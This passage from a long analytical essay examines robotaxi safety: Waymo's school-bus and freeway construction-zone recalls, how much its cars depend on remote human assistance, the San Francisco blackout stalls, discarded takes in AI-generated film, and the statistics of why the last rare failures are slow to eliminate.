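(14 ÷ 6)² ≈ 5.4

The human driver in Waymo's model would have hit her with more than five times the energy. But Waymo compared responses to "this same situation", which presumably means approaching at the same speed. A careful parent who saw a queue of cars, other children and a crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly. Under fairly hard braking, a car travelling at 12 miles an hour can stop in about 7 feet, whereas one travelling at 17 needs about 12 feet just to slow to 6. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough before the girl appeared, as well as how it behaved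 afterwards. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

### Deaths caused by driverless cars

As of late November 2026, no investigators in the United States or China were publicly known to have found a driverless car at fault for a death. This is weaker evidence for China, which has no public file of individual crash reports like the American one. Even in the United States, the companies file the federal reports, and the reports don't assign fault.

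The lack of such a finding is also weak evidence of how rare these deaths will be, since even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to measure a death rate.

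## Checking whether a repaired fault stays repaired

When a robotaxi company finds a dangerous fault, it can send a software update to every car within days, but learning whether the update worked can take months more. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses, and again in June 2026 because cars were driving into freeway construction zones. Both problems continued after the updates.

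A recall is a formal repair of a safety defect under US law. The company files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, how the company found it and what will fix it. It then files eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). If the problem persists, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Much of the doubt in an ordinary recall is about how many owners will bring their cars in, but Waymo owns all its cars, so the doubt is almost entirely about whether the update works.

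### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report, but it thought similar incidents had very likely happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

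Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had not caused the fault before the release. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes move off because the software classified it as being in the way.

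Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations in the same school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA asked in an email of 24 November whether Waymo would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

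On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the correction had reached every car, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding. The software had stopped the car and requested help from a remote worker, who wrongly answered that the bus's signals were off. This error had a different cause from the one in the recall but put children in the same danger. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also describes five human drivers who passed the same bus.

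On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

"Most incidents came after the fix" sounds like proof that the fix failed, but the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly 2 million miles a week. By the time of the query, the corrected software had been in use for about 50 weeks, at something like 4 million miles a week:

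miles with the fault ≈ 9 × 2 million = 18 million

miles since the fix ≈ 50 × 4 million = 200 million

If the update had changed nothing, more than 90% of the incidents should have come after it. If 60% did, the rate per mile fell by more than 80%. NHTSA hasn't published the actual share, and the total count isn't public either, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The agency may also have stopped counting well before November. So the update may have helped a great deal and still been inadequate.

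Waymo's statement about citations is limited evidence, because police issue a citation only if somebody sees or films the violation and an officer decides to act on it. Schools were also closed for a good part of the eight months between March and November. The statement is still mildly good news, but it suggests that citations continued for months after the recall.

### Freeway construction zones

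Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first known cases of its cars driving into construction zones came in April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
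| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving for the second time |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software |
| July | Freeway rides returned |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a new recall |

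The June recall covered 3,871 cars. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car could enter a closed lane at speed because it failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. The second is a fault in decision-making, so better sensors wouldn't fix it. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, said the car sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

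According to Waymo's amended filing of 2 July, the update addressed both faults. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. The filing dates the return to freeways to 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) puts it in July. Public rides may have resumed later than the driving itself.

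On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. That same day, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report from the Vietnamese news site Tiền Phong.

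California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman stressed that the November incidents had followed the restrictions and corrections made after May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

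The new recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and includes both the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy on 30 November. The temporary remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The June update had appeared to work for a while, since the earliest incident in the new recall dates from October. But the quiet period was too short to prove much. In the six months between the launch of freeway rides and the pause in May, Waymos are known to have entered construction zones on three dates, or about once every two months. Suppose that nothing had improved and that the cars then drove for two months after their return. The chance of no incident would have been:

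*e*⁻¹ ≈ 37%

By the rule of three, ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would have taken about six months without another such event. This estimate is rough because the amount of freeway driving changed and Waymo mentions "other events" in its filing without dating them.

The update may have helped even though the incursions returned. Waymo's filings describe 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By then Waymo had more cars, a larger service area in California and new freeway routes in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, but Waymo hasn't published the freeway mileage needed to check. Even if the rate fell, driverless cars were still entering road crews' work areas about twice a week.

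### Flooded roads

A company can also respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from the situation that causes it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed and kept going. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this temporary remedy covers 3,791 cars, and the company promises a permanent one later.

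CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A restriction like this works only if the company knows where the hazard will be. Waymo can avoid freeway construction zones by avoiding every freeway, but a street can flood within minutes where no map shows a risk.

### What one update can do to a fleet

Waymo took 12 days to update its whole fleet for school buses and 13 for construction zones, faster than any campaign could retrain thousands of human drivers. But an earlier update had introduced the school-bus fault.

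Cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as seven Waymos did when they drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. Treating those as seven independent errors would overstate the evidence, because they are closer to one error that seven cars shared. The calculation above therefore counted dates instead of cars.

Companies limit this danger by releasing software in stages, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Waymo's August release was in limited use for several weeks before it reached most of the fleet. The first event Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, after the wider release. Few cars had the software at first, and each would have encountered a school bus with its stop arm out only occasionally.

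Deliberate tests have limits too. A school transport official provided seven buses of different makes and a car park so Waymo could test two cars for four hours. He said Waymos committed two or three more violations afterwards. A car park has no side streets, impatient drivers or children running late. Freeway closures are even harder to reproduce, because crews arrange cones differently each time.

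A repair can also replace one error with another. Suppose that one freeway trip in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and that engineers make the software quicker to suspect one. In these invented figures, the number of missed closures falls tenfold, but false alarms become ten times as common:

| Per million freeway trips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closures the car fails to recognise | 1 | 0.1 |
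| Times the car slows for a closure that isn't there | 100 | 1,000 |

A car that slows without cause on a fast road risks being hit from behind, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is already smallest in rear-end crashes. No public evidence shows that the June update had this effect. The school-bus fault did come from a similar trade-off, because cars that give too much priority to keeping out of a bus's way will sometimes move when they should stay still. The correction made them stay still, so a sensible follow-up would be to check whether they now block buses more often.

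### Why the injury rate can still be low

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, even though its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. None of the 24 incursions described in the filings led to a collision, and injury rates don't include near misses, however dangerous. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so even an injury in a freeway construction zone wouldn't have affected Waymo's published comparison.

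Adding freeways would barely have changed the average. If each incursion had carried a 1% chance of a serious injury, the expected total would be:

24 × 0.01 = 0.24 serious injuries

An extra quarter of a crash would be too small to notice next to the about 55 serious-injury crashes that Waymo's figures imply it had avoided by June 2026.

Road workers might still be worse off. Waymo's large gain at junctions does little for someone repairing a freeway at night. Average safety across all road users can improve while the risk rises for a small group, such as road crews or children getting off a bus. This is the best argument for the DMV's decision to ban freeway driving before anyone was hurt while letting the service continue on city streets. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), the DMV had adopted rules in April that allow such targeted restrictions.

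Regulators can reasonably expect a known fault to disappear from robotaxis, even where the cars already do better than people, because a company can correct its whole fleet, while no agency can correct millions of human drivers at once. Waymo could object that people make these mistakes too. Five human drivers passed the Austin bus in January, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The objection has some force, because there is no published human benchmark for either fault, and Waymo's cars might pass fewer buses per encounter than people do.

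### Checks on a claimed repair

To judge a claimed repair, an analyst needs the number of incidents per opportunity before and after it. Total miles are a poor measure of opportunity, because a car that drives all summer encounters hardly any school buses. The definition of an incident must also stay the same. An analyst can't compare violations recorded by bus cameras before an update with police citations after it. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its cars encountered stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes, and how often they handled them incorrectly.

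Anyone judging a repair should also look at situations close to the repaired one. The January bus incident and the highway patrol's traffic hold both resembled earlier failures without repeating them exactly. Waymo's second recall of 19 November is another example. In May one of its cars correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle because its software didn't keep applying the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo had updated every car by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An obvious further test is whether a car also stops obeying a school bus's stop arm when a passing lorry hides it.

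| Fault | Measure of opportunity | Nearby situations to test | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Encounters with buses whose stop signals are on | Side streets, oncoming lanes, a stop arm hidden from view | Cameras on the buses |
| Freeway closures | Closed lanes and ramps on the car's route | Unusual cone layouts, police holding back traffic | Highway patrol and road-crew reports |
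| Flooded roads | Miles driven in or just after heavy rain | Slower streets, water that is hard to see at night | Weather and road-closure records |

Outside evidence matters because a company may not notice its own failures or may define them narrowly. Austin's school district, for instance, reported violations after Waymo had promised a remedy. Outside counts must be read as carefully as the company's. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving self-driving cars that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the state, so we can't tell whose cars crash more often without knowing each company's mileage.

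## Counting the human work behind the machine's result

A driverless car may get through a difficult junction because someone in an office answered a question about it, and a generated film may look flawless because someone deleted the bad clips. Neither kind of work is visible in the result. Anyone judging a near-human claim should find out how much of this work people did and whether they could still do it for many more cars or films.

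### How remote assistance works

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote assistance, the person only gives information or advice, and the car's software keeps driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, to dispatchers who advise human drivers.

Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven self-driving companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its cars send a request in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if they could safely go on alone. Software passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Easy tasks include checking whether the cabin is clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle.

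The car continues to make its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. If an answer arrives in time, the software can use or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then takes the next request from any car in the fleet.

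Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. When a Waymo hit the girl in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff can do more, according to the company's reply of 26 March. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This is remote driving, though slow and rare, and it saves sending someone out to a stranded car.

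### Cars per person

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Typical one-way signal delay | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |
| Top speed under remote control | 2 mph | 10 mph |
| How often staff help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

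Waymo told Markey that its ratio of staff to cars was confidential, but an estimate is easy to make from figures the company published the same day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time, 3,000 cars, more than 4 million miles a week and more than 400,000 rides a week:

cars per agent ≈ 3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43

agent-hours per week ≈ 70 × 168 = 11,760

miles per agent-hour ≈ 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 ≈ 340

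The 43 includes cars that are parked or charging, so mileage is a better guide to the workload. Mileage also gives a rough upper limit on how much help the cars get. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, they drive for about 267,000 hours a week. Even if every agent spent every minute of every shift helping a moving car, a person would be involved for only about 4% of that time.

This rules out a secret human driver for each car. *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, states that Waymo has one remote minder per car, but Waymo's figures contradict this. Kelly also thinks today's cars would probably be less safe than human drivers without the people behind them, though he admits that nobody knows. That broader argument is harder to dismiss, because even if people help only a small share of the time, a few seconds of advice could prevent a serious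 mistake.

The most useful number would be how often an agent's answer changes what a car does. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo objected that the raw number of requests is misleading because the cars resolve most of them alone, and that rivals could learn from it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, added that companies don't count sessions in the same way. These are fair objections to ranking companies by raw requests, but they apply much less to the number of answers per thousand miles that changed a car's plan, counted under a shared definition.

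Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues that a robotaxi and its remote staff should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. He makes this argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026), which discusses the Senate hearing where Waymo disclosed its staff in the Philippines. In his view, Waymo's low injury rate is a result for the cars and staff combined. Passengers need to know that combined rate, but an investor who expects the staff to disappear needs a rate for the cars alone, which no company has published.

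Tesla's ratio can't be estimated because the March letter gives no staff numbers. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that Tesla had roughly 50 robotaxis in the spring, most of them still with a safety operator in the passenger seat, but its fleet is now far larger. Waymo's figure is also becoming outdated, since its fleet grew by about half between February and November.

Even a current ratio would leave out much of the human work. Waymo's 70 agents, whom the company calls a small part of its support staff, don't include the mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews who keep its cars running. But a taxi with a driver also needs mechanics and cleaners, so it is reasonable to count only the people who influence the driving when the claim is about driving.

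### A wrong answer about a school bus

Markey's report criticises Waymo for using agents abroad, who make up half of its total. These agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, and their signals take longer to arrive. The best documented mistake by a Waymo agent, however, happened in Michigan.

In the Austin school-bus case of January 2026, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi answered "No" while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB.

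The car had done the right thing before it received help. Its software was supposed to reject unsafe advice, and Markey's report treats the case as evidence against that safeguard. The safeguard probably works better when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, for example, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Here the car had asked about something it was unsure of, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A safer rule would be to stay put whenever the car's cameras still show an extended stop arm, though the car would sometimes wait behind a bus whose arm is stuck.

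Rare human errors also add up across a large fleet. If agents answered 10,000 such questions a day and were right 99.9% of the time, they would still get ten wrong. Both figures are hypothetical because Waymo publishes neither, but the example shows why the error rate of human checks should be measured separately.

### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

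In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives a timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | First signal failures detected, with no notable problems for the cars |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides |
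| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at busy junctions. A pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times. But if 700 cars need help at the same moment, and 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each, the last car waits five minutes. It may then reach another dark traffic light a block later and join the queue again.

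Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation agency, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in Waymo's filing is for stops, about two per car. It also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

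The few remaining cases caused serious problems for the emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A California law now requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

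Overload may not have been the only cause of the delays. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* initially said that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed. The later filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention the network. If lost connections contributed, adding agents wouldn't fully solve the problem, because agents can't answer a car that is offline.

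Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software hadn't failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits the timeline, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend rides. But the software determined when a car would stop and wait, so the design of the cars contributed to the overload. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

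Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, it wouldn't say how many extra staff it had hired. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if the staff can't keep up. Such a limit would have helped in San Francisco if Waymo had applied it at five o'clock. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

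Signal delays had little to do with either failure, though much of the political argument has been about them. An agent in the Philippines receives a car's signal about a tenth of a second later than one in Michigan. That delay could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it hardly matters when the agent needs several seconds to answer, and even less when the car has been in a queue for minutes. A more useful disclosure would be the slowest 1% of response times, both on an ordinary day and during an emergency.

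### Discarded takes

Film-makers do most of their hidden work after the generator has finished. They generate many takes of each shot, keep the best and repair what they can. If 1 take in 20 is usable, a film with 40 shots needs about 800 takes:

40 ÷ 0.05 = 800

The number of takes needed varies widely from shot to shot. For any one shot, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 takes is usable, and being 95% sure of getting a usable one requires 59 takes. If only half of the usable takes also match the clothes and lighting in the neighbouring shots, the film needs about 1,600 takes.

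A well-known early example is *Air Head*, a 2024 short about a man with a balloon for a head, which the Toronto group Shy Kids made with Sora. Patrick Cederberg, one of its makers, guessed in an interview with the visual-effects site fxguide that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used. Because that ratio compares lengths of footage, the share of good takes could have been higher than 1 in 300. If an editor typically uses 3 seconds of a 15-second clip, for example, 300 to 1 means 60 clips generated for each one used. The team also corrected shots by hand, such as those where the balloon was the wrong colour.

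Better generators haven't necessarily reduced the number of takes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement involved more than 70,000 clips and about 100 people, five of them AI specialists. If the clips averaged five seconds, watching them all once would take about 97 hours. The total probably includes refinements of the same clip and material for several versions, so dividing it by the number of shots would exaggerate the failure rate. Producers may also choose to generate more clips when each one costs less.

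Live-action directors also discard most of what they shoot, so a high ratio alone doesn't make a generator worse than a camera. But it does make a finished film poor evidence of the generator's reliability. A model with 1 usable take in 5 and another with 1 in 50 could produce the same 40-shot film, though the first would need about 200 takes and the second about 2,000. Liang and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of a recent rate, since 6.7% of the generated clips convinced all three reviewers that they were real. A film-maker who needed clips of that standard would generate about 600 to get 40 shots.

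Comparing productions requires knowing the number of clips generated and used, the length of each, the hours people spent choosing and repairing them, and which shots were filmed with a camera. A company that reports only how quickly it made a film, or how small its team was, leaves out most of this.

### Errors that can't be thrown away

A bad take uses some computing time and a few seconds of an editor's attention, and the audience never sees it. People can therefore make a nearly faultless film with a generator that fails 95% of the time. A driving system can't rely on an editor to discard its failures, because they happen on the road.

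Discarding takes works only if the editor notices the faults, and that becomes harder when most takes are bad. Suppose 1 take in 20 is good, the editor accepts every good take, and 2% of the bad ones slip through:

share of accepted takes that are bad = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 28%

An editor who catches 98% of bad takes would still put a flawed clip in about 11 of the 40 shots. If a second, equally careful editor checked the accepted clips and made independent mistakes, the share of flawed shots would fall below 1%. It would fall much less if both editors overlooked the same kind of fault, such as a duplicated building in the background.

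Car companies can also discard some errors. They run new software in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and a car's planning software rejects many possible paths before it chooses one. On the road, remote assistance lets people catch errors in decisions that can wait. A car stopped at a dark signal or a closed lane can stay put until someone has checked its next move, though this may delay other drivers.

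A child running into the road leaves no time to ask remote staff for help. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 110 feet during a three-second wait for an answer. Waymo says its remote staff aren't there to prevent imminent collisions, so the software has to handle the fastest and most dangerous situations alone. Adding staff can reduce stranded cars and wrong turns, but it does little for these emergencies.

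The same limit applies to live generated video. In a video call with a generated presenter, each frame reaches the viewer almost as soon as it is made, so nobody can choose the best of 20 takes.

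## Explaining why the last failures take so long to remove

When nobody can discard a system's errors, engineers have to remove the causes, and this gets slower as the failures get rarer. Around 2014, a Waymo car gave Andrej Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still "not even near done".

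### What each further nine costs

Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Getting to 99% takes as much work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gives a steeper estimate. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of one of his talks, he said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work and that each further nine takes about ten times more effort. The two rules soon diverge:

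| Nines reached | Total effort if every nine costs the same | Total effort if each nine costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 111 |
| 6 | 6 | 111,111 |

Dolgov's estimate that a demonstration is 1% of the work fits a tenfold rule if the demonstration has one nine and the product has three. Under Karpathy's rule, the product would need a hundred nines to give the same 1%. But neither man defined "work". Dolgov seems to include backup systems and years of running a service, while Karpathy was describing rounds of engineering.

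Kevin Kelly's The Technium calls the equal-work rule workplace folklore and argues that the next nine always needs a new method, because more of the old one won't reach it. It then estimates that reaching full autonomy may take as much effort as all the work so far. Under the equal-work rule, that would be right if the cars still needed as many nines as they already have. Under the tenfold rule, even one more nine would take about nine times the effort of all the work so far.

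Some of the disagreement may arise because some people count the work of making failures rarer, while others count the work of proving that they are rarer. By the rule of three, showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles without a failure. Proving each additional nine of reliability could therefore take ten times as much effort as the last, even if achieving it did not.

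### A long tail of hazards

Philip Koopman attributes the delay to the number of different hazards on the road. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that companies might never reach acceptable safety by test-driving cars and fixing each failure they find. A few months later, his *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and complete a billion miles of testing.

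Two hypothetical cars each meet a surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 100 million miles. It meets each kind about ten times during testing, so with luck engineers can fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once every 100 billion miles, and meets only about 1% of them. Fixing those barely helps, because the car still meets a surprise about every 1.01 million miles.

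Real roads have both common and rare hazards. Suppose that hazard *i* occurs *r*ᵢ times per mile, and that engineers fix it perfectly as soon as a car meets it. The chance that no car has met it after *n* miles is exp(−*r*ᵢ*n*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Only hazards that no car has met still cause failures, so:

failure rate after *n* miles = sum over all hazards of *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ*n*)

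Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed nearly the same formula for a program that memorises every example and fails on anything new.

If *N* hazards all have the same rate *r*, the sum becomes *N* × *r* × exp(−*rn*), which falls exponentially. Each tenfold improvement then takes the same extra distance, about 2.3 ÷ *r* miles. This matches Karpathy's rule if work is measured in miles.

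The result is very different if the rates fall as *c* ÷ *i*², so that the second most common hazard is a quarter as frequent as the most common one and the tenth is a hundredth as frequent. An integral from zero to infinity closely approximates the sum, and substituting *u* = 1 ÷ *x* solves it:

∫ (*c* ÷ *x*²) × exp(−*cn* ÷ *x*²) d*x* = ½ × √(π*c* ÷ *n*)

The failure rate now falls only as one over the square root of the number of miles, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many miles.

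Suppose one car faces the long tail of hazards, the most common of which occurs once every 1,000 miles. A second car faces 1,645 hazards, each of which occurs once every million miles. Both cars start with one failure about every 608 miles.

| Miles driven | Miles per failure, equal rates | Miles per failure, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 608 | 608 |
| 1 million | 1,650 | 35,700 |
| 10 million | 13.4 million | 113,000 |
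| 100 million | practically no failures left | 357,000 |
| 10 billion | practically no failures left | 3.6 million |

After a million miles, the car with the long tail of rare hazards is more than 20 times as reliable as the other car, because its engineers quickly found the few common hazards. Early success is therefore a poor guide to the failures that remain.

The same example roughly follows Dolgov's rule. Engineers would have made about 56 repairs by one million miles and 560 by 100 million, so the tenfold improvement between those points took ten times as many repairs in total.

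These results depend heavily on how quickly the rates fall. Under Hutter's general formula, a tenfold improvement takes about 32 times as many miles if rates fall as 1 ÷ *i*³, but 1,000 times as many if they fall as 1 ÷ *i*¹·⁵. No robotaxi company has published the data needed to tell how quickly the rates fall on its own roads.

A hundredfold increase in mileage also takes much less time if the fleet is growing. Waymo's total mileage rose by 23% between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If it kept that pace every quarter, it would grow a hundredfold in about five and a half years. At a constant 51 million miles a quarter, the same increase would take more than 130 years. A company whose fleet grows fast enough could gain nines at a steady pace even on roads with a very long tail.

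### Imperfect fixes and shared lessons

The formula assumes that a repair always works and lasts. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes a model in which a learner can fail to master a situation or forget it later. If it masters an unfamiliar situation with probability *w* each time it meets it, and forgets a familiar one with probability *u* each time, the share of situations it gets wrong eventually settles at:

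*u* ÷ (*w* + *u*)

With *w* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.01, the result is about 1.1%, so the fleet's failure rate never falls much below a hundredth of its starting value, however far the cars drive. An update that breaks something the cars used to do correctly has the same effect as forgetting. Waymo's school-bus fault began with such an update.

Failures around school buses are hard to explain by the long tail alone. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many recent robotaxi problems, including those around school buses, are too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for unusual situations. Koopman avoids this objection in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by defining an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. But he adds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, and a definition that broad can't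 explain why some mistakes are harder to remove than others.

His examples are more persuasive. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign will soon let go and cross, and the car can then move off. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a movable pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. People, poles and stop signs are all ordinary, but the way they combine here is unusual. Twenty features that can each be present or absent already allow about a million combinations (2²⁰), so even a huge data set will miss many of them.

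Koopman also warns that retraining may not remove a known fault. He speculates that faults are harder to remove from end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving.

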